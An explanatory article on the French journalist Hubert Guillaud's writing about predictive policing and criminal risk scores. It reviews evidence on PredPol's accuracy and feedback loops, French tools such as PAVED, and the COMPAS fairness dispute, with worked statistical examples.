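# Hubert Guillaud on predictive policing and criminal risk scores

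## Guillaud's journalism and the two kinds of tool he wrote about

Hubert Guillaud is a French journalist who writes about digital technology and its effects on public life. He has written about two uses of statistics in criminal justice, predictive policing and risk scores. Predictive policing software uses past police data to estimate where crime will occur or who will be involved in it. The best-known example is PredPol, a Californian product that ranked small areas of a city by expected crime. A risk score is a number or grade that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss a court date. The most disputed is COMPAS, which American courts use and which critics accuse of bias against Black defendants. Because police use PredPol to direct patrols and judges use COMPAS in decisions about defendants, a bad PredPol forecast may waste an evening's patrol, while a bad COMPAS score may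 keep someone in jail.

### Career and publications

For many years Guillaud was editor-in-chief of InternetActu, an online magazine about digital technology and the research on it. He also worked as an expert at its publisher, the Fing (Fondation internet nouvelle génération), a French think tank. *Tous les rouages du numérique, du sol au plafond* (Souveraine Tech, 2022), an interview with him from April 2022, lists both posts in its introduction. He had left InternetActu by that November, when Porlan photographed him in Paris. Porlan's caption, in *Hubert Guillaud, journaliste spécialiste des systèmes techniques et numériques* (2022), lists *Coincés dans Zoom* ("Stuck in Zoom"), published that October, as his latest book. Its subtitle is a question about who profits from remote work.

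He now writes Dans les algorithmes ("Inside the algorithms"), a site about automated calculation in government, work and politics. In 2025 the Paris publisher La Fabrique published his book *Les algorithmes contre la société* ("Algorithms against society"). The book extends his criticism to scoring in general, meaning the use of calculated grades to sort people for public services, jobs, credit or punishment.

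### How he relays research

Most of what Guillaud has published on court algorithms is his reading of other people's research, and he is open about this. Guillaud (2026), in *Auditer l'IA*, refers readers to his earlier articles on COMPAS and describes them as "relayant les analyses" (relaying the analyses) of two American researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Ben Green. An argument about COMPAS on his site may therefore be his own or that of a researcher he is relaying, and anyone who wants to test it has to know whose it is.

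The site's labels are a first guide to whether Guillaud is giving his own opinion or summarising someone else's work. Pieces marked "Book-club" are readings of books, and pieces marked "Édito" carry his own opinions. In the editorial *IA : un conflit de classe*, Guillaud (2026) begins by admitting, in the first person, that his reading of the world is sometimes a little binary, then argues that attitudes to AI divide along class lines. His opinions are harder to pick out in the book readings, because they appear in the middle of the summary.

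A passage from his reading of Green's *Algorithmic Realism*, a manual for people who manage data in public bodies, shows this mixing. Guillaud (2026), in *Pour un réalisme algorithmique*, first recounts two of Green's projects. In Memphis, Green helped build tools to identify housing in need of renovation, but the city dropped them once the team had left. In Boston, he was trying to speed up the ambulances when he found that many calls came from people who needed social services more than emergency medicine. He proposed a dedicated team for them, which freed ambulances for urgent cases. Guillaud then remarks that designing algorithms to improve society is not so simple, and continues: "Comme on le répète ici, les calculs sont plus souvent défaillants qu'autre chose" (roughly, "as we keep saying here, calculations are faulty more often than not"). The next sentence gives a reason, that data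 science supplies no method for the job, and ends with "avance Green" ("Green argues").

The word "ici" (here) means Guillaud's own site, so the judgement that calculations usually fail is his, while the explanation is Green's. Guillaud makes a claim about how often systems fail but gives no count in the passage to support it. The two projects just described do not supply one either, since one came to nothing and the other succeeded after Green changed the question. Green makes a narrower claim about what data scientists learn to do. A hurried reader could easily think that Green had found most algorithms to be defective.

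Guillaud sometimes separates his own views more clearly from those he reports, especially where he disagrees. *Auditing AI*, a short book by eleven authors that he reviewed in December 2026, uses Facebook's advertising system to show the democratic value of outside audits. Journalists at the American newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that the system allowed discriminatory targeting, and the US Justice Department reached a settlement with the company in 2022. Guillaud attributes the book's lesson to the researchers ("Pour les chercheurs"), then writes that one could draw quite a different one from the same case. He observes that audits are difficult and slow, and that the penalty was a derisory 115,000 dollars. He still concludes that audits remain the least bad option available.

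These signs do not always show whose idea a sentence expresses. Guillaud uses bold type for what he finds important, including Green's programme in the reading of Green and his own dissent in the review of *Auditing AI*. Citations inside a reading can also be ambiguous. While summarising Green's criticism of current data science, Guillaud quotes the political scientist James Scott, citing the French edition of Scott's book, but does not make clear whether he took the quotation from Green's manual or added it himself. In a 2021 interview with PAC, a Belgian cultural association, he called the existing alternatives to commercial digital technology minor and underfunded, and credited a book by Julia Laïnae and Nicolas Alep with the thesis that digital promises never steered the industry, which makes his own view hard to separate from theirs. Where the attribution is unclear, a cautious reader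 will check the original work.

### His pieces on police and courts, by date

Guillaud published an early article on algorithms in public policy, "L'austérité est un algorithme" ("Austerity is an algorithm"), in InternetActu on 6 February 2018. ANAS, the French association of social workers, cites it in an essay on rule by algorithm. Its title suggests a focus on public spending rather than crime, but his writing on police and courts is part of the same wider interest. In 2019 he discussed at length Green's earlier book, *The Smart Enough City*, which drew on Green's experience as a data scientist in several American cities.

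In his Souveraine Tech interview of 8 April 2022, Guillaud said that civil liberties are not among the parameters of a facial recognition system, a predictive policing system or a contact-tracing app, however precise and fair each may be. He added that justice and liberty do not fit in an Excel spreadsheet. This objection would hold even if the forecasts were proven accurate. An obvious reply is that legislators can protect liberties without turning liberty into a variable, by setting rules on, for instance, what data the software may use or what an officer may do with the result. Earlier in the interview, Guillaud had criticised France's family benefits office for grading households by risk to choose whom to check.

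Guillaud's earliest article on record that mentions COMPAS appeared in Dans les algorithmes on 10 October 2024. It concerns Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and what AI can and cannot do. Guillaud's book *Les algorithmes contre la société* followed in 2025. He returned to COMPAS in his reading of *Algorithmic Realism*, dated 6 October 2026, and in his review of *Auditing AI*, published on 3 December 2026. The controversy over the score began with a ProPublica investigation in 2016, and researchers produced many studies of it over the next decade, which Guillaud could draw on in his articles.

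### Forecasts about places and forecasts about people

Predictive policing covers more than one technique. *La police prédictive, entre science du crime et technique de gestion policière*, a lecture at the ENS Paris-Saclay (Lagrange-Dupuis, 2023), opens with a part entitled "Non pas une, mais des polices prédictives" (not one predictive policing but several). Statewatch, a London organisation that monitors civil liberties in Europe, covers geographic and person-focused systems in separate chapters of a study of Belgium, France, Germany and Spain.

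Place-based prediction ranks small areas by expected crime. Its main input is a file of the type, time and place of past offences. Some systems add features of the neighbourhood. In a survey of French tools, La Quadrature du Net (2024), a digital rights group, mentions schools, shops and metro stations. The software produces a map or a ranked list for a coming period. Commanders use it to decide where to send patrols, and officers decide what to do when they get there. PredPol supplied such forecasts daily, using a method that La Vie des idées (2016) traces to earthquake prediction.

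France tried the approach on a small range of offences. According to La Quadrature du Net, Etalab, a state data office, developed PredVol in 2015 to estimate the risk of car theft. The Val-d'Oise, north of Paris, tested it in 2016, and the authorities abandoned it in 2017 or 2018. The Gendarmerie, which polices most of rural France, began work on PAVED in 2017 and tried it from 2018 in several départements, for car theft and burglary. It put the project on hold in 2019, shortly before a planned national rollout. La Quadrature du Net (2025), in a later report on the French police, defines the purpose of such forecasts as focusing police activity on certain areas. They name no suspects, but they affect people who live in or pass through the highest-ranked areas.

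Person-based prediction tries to identify people who may commit a crime or be the victim of one. It uses data about people and their connections to produce a list of names or a rating for each person. Chicago's "Heat List" is an early example. A Boing Boing article reposted on Seenthis says the list was made by data mining to identify likely gang members, with the stated aims of reducing violence and keeping those listed from being killed. The same article cites a peer-reviewed evaluation in which being on the list raised a person's chances of arrest. That result shows that the people listed bore the police attention, but it does not alone show that the list was wrong, since people at high risk of violence might have been arrested more often anyway.

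*Predictive policing*, by Cushing and Masnick, relays a more recent American case from the news site 404 Media. In September 2026, units of the US Border Patrol were analysing citizens' financial activity and other data and passing the results to local police, who then stopped drivers whom nobody suspected of a specific crime. Because one organisation produces the forecast and another makes the stop, drivers have a harder time learning why they were stopped.

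Risk scores also concern individuals, but at a later stage, once the police have arrested someone. The usual inputs are the person's age, criminal record and, in some systems, answers to a questionnaire. The output is a grade, which in COMPAS runs from 1 to 10. A judge may consider the grade when deciding on pretrial release or a sentence, and a parole board may use one when deciding on early release. Guillaud describes COMPAS as a system that helps judges reach their "verdicts" by calculating the risk that people under arrest will reoffend. The French word is a little loose, since the score bears on what happens to a defendant before the trial or after a conviction, not on guilt.

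### Recorded crime and the two kinds of error

All of these tools learn from the crimes recorded in police files. The total number of crimes committed is higher and partly unknown. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries in a year. In the first, most households have insurance and need a police report to make a claim, so 80 burglaries are recorded. In the second, fewer people have insurance or trust the police, so only 40 are. Software trained on these records will rate the first district as twice as dangerous, even though both had the same number of burglaries.

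The size of the gap depends on the offence. Owners usually report stolen cars, so car theft, the target of PredVol, is one of the safer offences to forecast. Hardly anyone reports drug possession, which is recorded mainly when an officer finds it, so the records reflect where police patrol as much as where the drugs are. If forecasts then send more patrols to the same streets, they can create a feedback loop in which the extra patrols add records and those records raise the next forecast.

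Risk scores can be wrong about a person in two ways. A false positive is a person rated high risk who does not reoffend, such as a man with two old theft convictions who leaves jail and commits no further offence. A false negative is a person rated low risk who later offends, such as a woman with a clean record who commits a burglary a month after her rating. If the judge follows the score, the man may spend weeks in detention needlessly. In the woman's case, the person harmed is the burglary victim.

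The rate of such errors depends on which group they are divided by. Suppose a score rates 50 of 100 defendants as high risk and the other 50 as low risk. In the high-risk group, 30 reoffend and 20 do not. In the low-risk group, 10 reoffend and 40 do not. The 20 false positives are 40 percent of the people rated high risk (20 out of 50), but 33 percent of the people who did not reoffend (20 out of 60). The 10 false negatives are 20 percent of those rated low risk and 25 percent of those who reoffended. All of these percentages are correct, so two writers can describe the same score with different figures. Changing the threshold for "high risk" does not remove the problem, since a lower threshold catches more of the people who will reoffend but also flags more who will not.

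Weaknesses in the files also affect the counts. Researchers cannot observe reoffending directly, so they usually count new arrests instead. Someone who reoffends without being arrested is counted as a false positive if their score was high and as a correct prediction if it was low. Detention hides other errors. When a judge keeps someone in jail because of a high score, that person has little chance to show that the score was wrong.

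## Crime forecasts by place: accuracy and feedback loops

In his known comments on predictive policing, Guillaud discusses the practice in general and does not assess PredPol or the French tools. In 2022 he objected to it on grounds of civil liberties rather than accuracy. When he wrote in 2026 that calculations usually fail, he was referring to data science as a whole.

Other writers examined PredPol much more closely and argued that it predicts little that an ordinary crime map does not already show. They also argued that it reinforces its own data through a feedback loop. Good accuracy results cannot rule out this loop, because when patrols record crimes where the software sent them, they also make its forecast look correct.

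### The earthquake model

Each day PredPol marked a set of small squares on a map, for example 20 squares with sides of 150 metres. To choose them, the software estimated the expected crime at every point of the city as the sum of two parts. The mathematician George Mohler, one of the company's founders, published versions of the formula:

λ(x, y, t) = μ(x, y) + Σ g(x − xᵢ, y − yᵢ, t − tᵢ, Mᵢ)

Here λ is the expected rate of crime at the point (x, y) at time t. The background rate, μ, reflects how much crime the place usually has. The sum runs over all earlier crimes, and g is the extra risk each one adds. M is the type of offence. In Mohler's model of Chicago, g shrinks exponentially with distance and time, so an old or distant crime adds almost nothing.

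Suppose a square averages one burglary every 50 days, a background rate of 0.02 a day. A burglary next door yesterday adds 0.01 to today's rate, and this addition halves every week. If no other burglary follows, the expected rate falls from 0.03 today to 0.0225 in two weeks and continues towards 0.02. The software makes this calculation for every square in the city and marks those with the highest rates.

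The second term comes from the study of aftershocks. In 2008, the French seismologist David Marsan published a method for identifying which earthquakes had triggered which others, without assuming anything about the physical mechanism. Benbouzid (2016), in *Who Benefits from the Crime?*, says this work influenced PredPol. He adds that the idea of contagious crime predates the software, since criminologists had studied "repeat victimization" since the 1980s. PredPol's slogan was "More Than a Hotspot Tool". An ordinary hotspot map already captures the background rate, so the slogan is true only if the aftershock term improves the forecast.

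### Comparisons with a simple map

Ismaël Benslimane, working in Grenoble with Cortecs, a university group for critical thinking about science, tried to measure that improvement. He reports in *Étude critique d'un système d'analyse prédictive appliqué à la criminalité* (2014) that neither PredPol nor the Kent police, a PredPol customer in England, gave him anything he could use. But Mohler had a paper in press on homicide and gun crime in Chicago, and the city publishes its crime records. Benslimane selected the same offences for 2007 to 2012 and obtained 78,887 records, compared with Mohler's 78,852. He then laid a grid of 150-metre squares over the city and aligned it with a screenshot of PredPol's grid.

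Benslimane wrote five simple forecasting programs. One chose squares at random. Two others also chose at random but gave squares with more past crime better odds, and the last two ranked the squares by past crime and chose those at the top. Each of these two methods had one version with a fixed crime history and one with a history updated daily. The programs marked up to 500 of about 26,900 squares for each day from 2010 to 2012, and he counted the share of crimes that fell inside them. The ranking with daily updates captured the largest share.

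Benslimane compared the simple ranking's results with a curve he read off a graph in Mohler's paper. He used a standardised area under the curve, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect forecast scores 1. In the range that Mohler recommended for Chicago, 250 to 500 squares a day, the simple ranking scored 0.559 and Mohler's model 0.557. Over the whole range from 0 to 500 squares, they scored 0.541 and 0.542. Benslimane put the uncertainty at 0.01, so the two methods tied. All four scores are close to 0.5 partly because 500 squares cover less than 2 percent of the city, and an area that small can contain only a limited share of its shootings.

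Benslimane's explanation is that gun crime in Chicago is very unevenly spread. PredPol had advertised that it could predict 50 percent of these crimes by marking 10.3 percent of the city's area. That figure is less impressive given how much crime a plain ranking catches in the same way.

The study covers only one city and one group of offences, and its margin of error could hide a small advantage for either side. Benbouzid points out that Benslimane could compare only scores, because PredPol refused to publish its algorithm. Shootings may also be a poor test of a product sold largely for property crime, where repeat offences at the same address are a familiar pattern.

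Benbouzid therefore asked Marsan to try his own earthquake method on Chicago data, particularly burglaries. After a week's work, Marsan found that triggering accounted for only 1.7 percent of future events in his best model. He wrote that the results "cast strong doubts" on whether such models could outperform simple smoothed hotspot maps, at least for those data. This is stronger evidence than the tie Benslimane found, because it measures the aftershock effect directly and for burglary, an offence that should suit the method. But Marsan tested his own algorithm, not the company's code, which may have fitted the decay of that effect differently.

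He also raised a problem that more data would not solve. The model assumes that the pattern of crime stays the same over time, but burglaries were distributed differently in 2015 than in 2014. Burglars may change their habits, possibly because the police have started to follow forecasts, whereas earthquakes are not affected by attempts to predict them.

### Why police forces bought it

Benbouzid attributes the product's success partly to marketing, given how little the forecasts added. A leaked contract with the police of Modesto, California, gave the force a 60 percent discount in exchange for promoting the software. Investors had put $1.3 million into the company in 2012 and $2.4 million more in 2014, and wanted quick growth. Mohler and his co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham, an archaeologist, held shares.

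The software also helped commanders manage officers. It coloured each square using location data from patrol cars. A square stayed red until a car passed through, turned blue after the first visit, and turned green once officers had spent enough time there, for example 5 percent of a working day. Commanders could then see whether patrols had gone where they should. According to Benbouzid, the police cared more about this control over patrols than about the quality of the predictions, and a simple map with the same tracking could have provided it.

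Guillaud wanted public buyers to have better ways to examine such products. One model he suggested was *Nos Systèmes*, a project of the Fing, the think tank that published his InternetActu.

### The developers' trial and the check in Plainfield

The company claimed that PredPol reduced crime. Its best-known figure came from the Foothill division of Los Angeles, where recorded crime fell by 12 percent in the six months after police began using the software, while it rose by 0.4 percent in the rest of the city. This comparison cannot separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes in Foothill. Benslimane could not check it because the city's public crime data site went back only six months.

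The developers later published better evidence in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015), which compared the aftershock model with crime analysts who made maps using their existing methods. The trials covered three police divisions in Los Angeles and two in Kent. In Los Angeles, officers received either the algorithm's squares or the analyst's, chosen at random each day, which deals with the main weakness of the Foothill comparison. The model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did. Patrols that followed it reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols that followed the analysts' maps had no significant effect.

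This is the best evidence in PredPol's favour, and it is consistent with the findings from Chicago. Mohler and colleagues compared the model with human analysts, while Benslimane compared it with a ranking that a computer updated every day. A computer may beat an analyst because it counts every crime and never skips an update, but a simple computer ranking does the same. To justify the aftershock term, the developers would have needed a third group of patrols guided by such a ranking. Since they held shares in the product they were testing, it would also have been useful for outsiders to repeat the test.

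In 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup, an American newsroom that investigates technology, published *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*. They examined 23,631 predictions that the software had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Fewer than 100, or under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that someone later reported to the police. They analysed only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, so the company could not easily reply that patrols had deterred the predicted crimes. A police captain told the journalists that the department had hardly used the software.

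The figure does not settle whether PredPol predicted crime better than a map, though it does mean that officers should not expect to find a burglary in progress. Crime is rare in any one small square on any one day. If a random square had a 0.1 percent chance of a burglary and a marked square had a 0.4 percent chance, the software would be four times better than chance and still wrong 249 times out of 250. Sankin and Mattu measured the share of predictions that came true, whereas the trial measured the share of crimes that were predicted.

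In Guillaud's summary of Green, formal guarantees of performance cover only an algorithm's technical behavior, not its uses and effects. Plainfield also illustrates this point, because even an accurate forecast cannot reduce crime if officers ignore it.

The company had by then renamed itself Geolitica. The Los Angeles police had dropped the software in 2020, citing its cost. In September 2023 the magazine Wired reported that Geolitica would close at the end of the year and that SoundThinking, the larger company that makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, was taking over Geolitica's engineers and some of its patents.

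### How a forecast can feed on itself

A small example shows how a feedback loop arises. Two areas have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 records in the first and 40 in the second. Each day, the police send their only patrol to the area with more records. The patrol finds and records one offence wherever it goes.

On the first day the patrol goes to the first area, which then has 61 records. The patrol returns there every day because that area still has more records. After 100 days the first area has 160 records and the second still has 40. The first area's share of recorded crime has risen from 60 to 80 percent, although both areas have the same amount of crime. An analyst who checked the forecasts against the new records would find every forecast correct.

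The result depends largely on the rule for sending patrols. If the police split them in proportion to records, the first area gets 60 of the next 100 patrols and the second gets 40. The recorded totals become 120 and 80, so the first area's share is still 60 percent. That share no longer grows, but it does not move towards the true figure of 50 percent either, so the original error becomes permanent.

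Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this effect in Oakland, California. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), they ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug offences to generate predictions for each day of 2011. For comparison, they estimated where drug use occurred by combining a national health survey with a model of the city's population. Estimated use was spread widely across Oakland, while the police records clustered in a few poorer neighbourhoods with mostly non-white residents. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

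Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers' presence would increase recorded crime by 20 percent in each targeted square. When they fed the additional records back into the algorithm, its estimates for those squares rose further above its estimates for the others. This was a simulation, and Oakland did not have the software. Benbouzid says the city's council was close to accepting a promotional offer when activists objected. Survey answers about drug use are also an imperfect guide to drug offences, since street dealing may be concentrated in different places from drug use.

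Danielle Ensign and colleagues modelled this feedback mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They represent police records as an urn with balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day a ball is drawn at random, the patrol goes to the area of that colour, and the ball is put back. If the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. Patrols are therefore allocated in proportion to recorded crime, with an element of chance. When both areas have equal crime, the shares of the two colours settle at an arbitrary level. When one area has even slightly more crime, such as 10 percent more, its colour gradually takes over the urn, and in the long run almost every patrol goes there.

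Their correction discards some of the crimes that patrols find, and discards more from the places patrols visit most. When a patrol finds a crime in one area, the police enter it in the forecasting data with a probability equal to the other area's share of the records. In the example, the first area gets 60 percent of the patrols, but the police enter only 40 percent of the crimes found there, so it gains 0.24 records a day (0.6 × 0.4). The second area gets 40 percent of the patrols, and the police enter 60 percent of the crimes found there, which gives the same rate. After 100 days each area has gained about 24 records, and the first area's share has fallen from 60 to about 57 percent. It continues towards 50 as more data arrive.

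The method works without access to the forecasting software because it changes only the input data. It requires the police to note which records came from patrols and how likely each patrol was. It corrects only for where officers went, so if they stop more people in one area than in the other during identical patrols, the discarding rule does not remove that bias.

### Replies about victims' reports and arrests

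PredPol's makers answered that they did not forecast drug offences and relied on crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft. Benbouzid agrees that the data came more from complaints than from arrests. This considerably weakens the Oakland result as a criticism of PredPol, because a burglary victim calls the police whether or not a patrol is nearby.

In the two-area example, suppose residents of each area also report one crime a day. If the software uses these reports and ignores crimes that patrols find, the records after 100 days are 160 and 140, and the first area's share has fallen to 53 percent. If the software also counts one crime a day that patrols find in the area with more records, the totals are 260 and 140, and the share is 65 percent. Over a longer period it approaches two thirds. Ensign and colleagues conclude more generally that residents' reports weaken the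 feedback loop but do not remove it while the data include crimes that patrols find. A vendor that excludes those crimes altogether has a good answer to the charge of feedback.

That answer raises another problem, which Benbouzid considers more serious. Some victims never go to the police, so software that learns from complaints will direct patrols towards people who complain and away from people who do not. He concludes that the danger is less police discrimination than the exclusion of part of the population from public protection. One possible remedy comes from researchers in Boston, who used residents' reports of graffiti and broken street lights to measure neglect and adjusted the figures for how readily each neighbourhood reports such things.

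The founders also looked for racial bias in their own trial. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) compared arrests in Los Angeles on days when officers followed the algorithm with arrests on days when they followed an analyst. Each racial and ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. There were more arrests in the squares the algorithm chose, but there was also more crime, and after adjustment for the difference in crime the arrest rate was lower or unchanged.

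This is evidence against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more unequal than they already were. It is little help in judging whether the existing pattern was fair, because the analysts worked from the same police force's records. Comparing alternating days also doesn't test the feedback loop, which needs time to build up and would affect the data behind both maps.

### The French tools

The criticism about feedback loops is weak for the French tools PredVol and PAVED, because they forecast thefts and burglaries, which victims usually report. The important question about both tools, which were shelved by 2019, is whether they forecast crime more accurately than a simple map.

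Towns have also bought or built their own tools. La Quadrature du Net's *La police prédictive en France* (2024) examines two of them alongside PAVED. They are Smart Police, which the start-up Edicia sells to municipal police forces, and M-Pulse, a project of the city of Marseille with the company Engie Solutions, formerly called "Observatoire Big Data de la Tranquillité Publique" (big data observatory of public tranquillity). La Quadrature du Net finds that these technologies apparently have little or no effect on crime. The group campaigns against predictive policing, but its finding fits the doubts about PredPol, and the suppliers should produce the evidence of a benefit.

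Feedback may be a greater risk in the towns than it was for PAVED, because municipal officers deal with many minor offences and nuisances that enter the files only when a patrol notes them. A tool that learns from such notes is closer to the Oakland simulation than to a burglary forecast.

The newest French case is a police experiment with AI to prevent riots, which Allan Blanvillain described on the technology site Journal du Geek on 21 October 2026. According to his article, *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA* (2026), the aim is to "prévenir les émeutes" (prevent riots) by predicting crowd movements, as several other countries already do. Two days later, Atlantico asked in *Maintien de l'ordre et/ou contrôle social* (2026) whether such technology is reliable and who besides offenders might become a target.

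Riots are far rarer than burglaries, and each may have its own cause, so a model has few examples to learn from and the police have few chances to find out whether it works. Even for more common crimes, evaluation can be difficult: Benslimane compared two methods on almost 79,000 offences and still could not tell the methods apart. A false alarm about a riot could also be hard to recognise. If officers deploy in force and no riot follows, they may credit the deployment, although the evening might have been quiet without them.

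## Risk scores in court: accuracy, bias and the judge's role

Guillaud presents COMPAS mainly as evidence that outside audits can work. In his review of *Auditing AI*, he writes that ProPublica showed that the system tended to rate more white than Black defendants as lower risk. He calls the investigation a fine example of an audit, and notes that many researchers have since studied how the score works, what data went into it and how it affects judges.

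This summary is correct but understates ProPublica's charge. A score could rate more white defendants as low risk simply because police rearrest fewer of them. ProPublica's more serious finding was that, among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as risky about twice as often as white ones. The company that sells COMPAS denied that this was bias, and Guillaud's passage on the score omits its reply.

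### What goes into a score

Courts used risk scores long before they had computers. According to *COMPAS*, a 2022 study by Bidou, Hillebrand and colleagues, engineering students at Mines Paris, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess proposed tables of about 21 factors in the 1930s to estimate who would reoffend. The Stanford sociologist Angèle Christin describes the modern method in *Sécurité totale*, an issue of the Cahiers de la sécurité et de la justice. Developers take a file of old cases, for example from 1970 to 1975, and check who reoffended within five years. They use a regression to measure how strongly each characteristic was associated with reoffending. The software then applies the resulting equation to a new defendant, such as a 35-year-old man with five convictions, two of them for violence.

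Christin counts more than sixty such tools in American courts. Virginia developed one that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date, based on facts such as past drug use, recent employment and whether officials could verify the person's address.

Northpointe, now called Equivant, created COMPAS in 1999. Its inputs include the defendant's criminal record, the current charge and a long questionnaire, but not race. Some questions are about whether the defendant's friends drink, use drugs or belong to a gang, and one is about how often the defendant feels bored. Christin says there are 110 questions, while Bidou and colleagues mention 137 criteria. Most may not affect the main score. Equivant said in 2018 that its risk scale used only six inputs and that it used the other answers to assess needs, such as drug treatment.

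The ten-point scale ranks a defendant's risk against a reference group of offenders, which Northpointe divided into ten equal parts. A score of 10 places the defendant among the riskiest tenth. The scores are not probabilities, so an 8 does not mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. The company labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide on pretrial release, and New York's parole board has used it to decide on early release. In Wisconsin, police arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 at the wheel of a car after a shooting, but he denied any part in it. The trial court consulted his COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that the use of the score had denied him a fair process.

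In July 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence, finding that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. It also required written warnings with future scores and barred judges from making the score the deciding factor in a prison sentence. That limit is hard to enforce because nobody can measure how much a score influenced a judge.

### The dispute over Broward County

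ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 pretrial cases, matched them to criminal records and looked for new offences over two years. Their main comparison covered 7,214 people. They counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, so their "high risk" group includes people the company calls medium risk.

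Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had scored 5 or more. Among those who did reoffend, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score. COMPAS produced more false positives among Black defendants and more false negatives among white ones. After the journalists adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a higher score.

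Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test. A judge who sees a score needs to know what share of people with that score reoffend, and whether that share differs by race. In ProPublica's data, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants with a score of 5 or more reoffended. Four researchers who reviewed the dispute in The Washington Post (2016) also found similar rates at individual scores. For example, about 60 percent of each group with a score of 7 reoffended. Statisticians call a score with this property calibrated.

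In 2019, the economist Matias Barenstein found a mistake in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had applied its two-year limit incorrectly and kept too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36 to 45 percent. The figures of 63 and 59 percent are therefore both too high. The mistake does not affect the false positive or false negative rates, so it does not change ProPublica's main finding.

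### Why both sides can be right

Suppose a score flags some members of two groups, A and B, as high risk. Each group has 1,000 members. In both groups, 60 percent of the people flagged reoffend, and the score flags 60 percent of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in their base rates of reoffending, which are 50 percent in A and 30 percent in B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
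| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 300 | 580 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 = 40% | 120 of 700 = 17% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in either group, which meets Northpointe's requirement. But among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B, which is ProPublica's complaint.

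The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the relationship as a formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, p is the base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. In the example, PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 for both groups. Only p / (1 − p) differs, at 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, so the false positive rates are 40 percent for group A and 17 percent for group B.

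A developer could raise the threshold for group A until its false positive rate fell to 17 percent. The score would then miss more of that group's reoffenders, and people with the same estimated risk would be treated differently depending on their group. If the score could somehow reach 17 percent and still flag 300 reoffenders in group A, a flag would be right 78 percent of the time in group A and 60 percent in group B, so it would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups.

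Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their result covers scores that give each person a probability, without any threshold. If such a score is calibrated, its average in each group equals the base rate p. Now suppose that people who do not reoffend have the same average score, x, in both groups, and that people who do reoffend have the same average score, y. In each group:

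(1 − p)x + py = p

When the two groups have different base rates, this equation can hold in both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means the score predicts every case perfectly.

Unequal false positive rates are therefore weak evidence that Northpointe designed a discriminatory formula, since any imperfect but calibrated score can produce them when base rates differ. They are still good evidence about whom the mistakes harm. Bidou and colleagues quote researchers who argue that choosing between the measures is a question of values and law, which the people concerned should decide, not statisticians. A false positive also does much less harm if the court responds to a high rating by offering help than if it responds with imprisonment.

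### Bias in the arrest records

All of these rates use new arrests as a proxy for new offences. If errors in police records differ between groups, a score can pass Northpointe's test and still mislead the judge.

Suppose that 500 people in each group really reoffend, but police arrest all 500 in group A and only 300 in group B. The records then show the same base rates as before, 50 and 30 percent. The score looks calibrated, although it wrongly treats group B as safer, and some of the 120 "false positives" in group B are people who reoffended without being caught. Correcting this requires better data on offending, whichever definition of fairness is used. But if the base rates really do differ, the conflict that Chouldechova described remains even with perfect records.

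Christin reports that critics usually begin by pointing out that postcodes and employment are closely linked to race in segregated American cities. Developers then offer to remove both variables. Critics answer that the equation is still trained on cases from the 1990s and early 2000s, when courts jailed poor Black people far more than others. The critics have the stronger argument, because removing a postcode does not change the outcome that the software is trained to predict. As with forecasts about places, the records are less reliable for drug possession than for robbery.

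Christin also objects that courts have risk scores for petty urban crime, which mostly poor people commit, but none for financial crime. Even perfectly accurate scores would not change which crimes the tools cover.

### Volunteers and a formula with two variables

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than people without legal training. For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, they took 1,000 defendants from ProPublica's data and wrote a short description of each that gave sex, age, current charge and criminal record but not race. They recruited 400 people online, who each read 50 descriptions, predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after every answer whether it was right.

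The volunteers were right 62 percent of the time on average. When Dressel and Farid took the majority answer of 20 people for each defendant, accuracy rose to 67 percent, compared with 65 percent for COMPAS. A separate group who also saw the defendant's race did about as well. The volunteers also produced more false positives for Black defendants, even when they weren't told the defendant's race.

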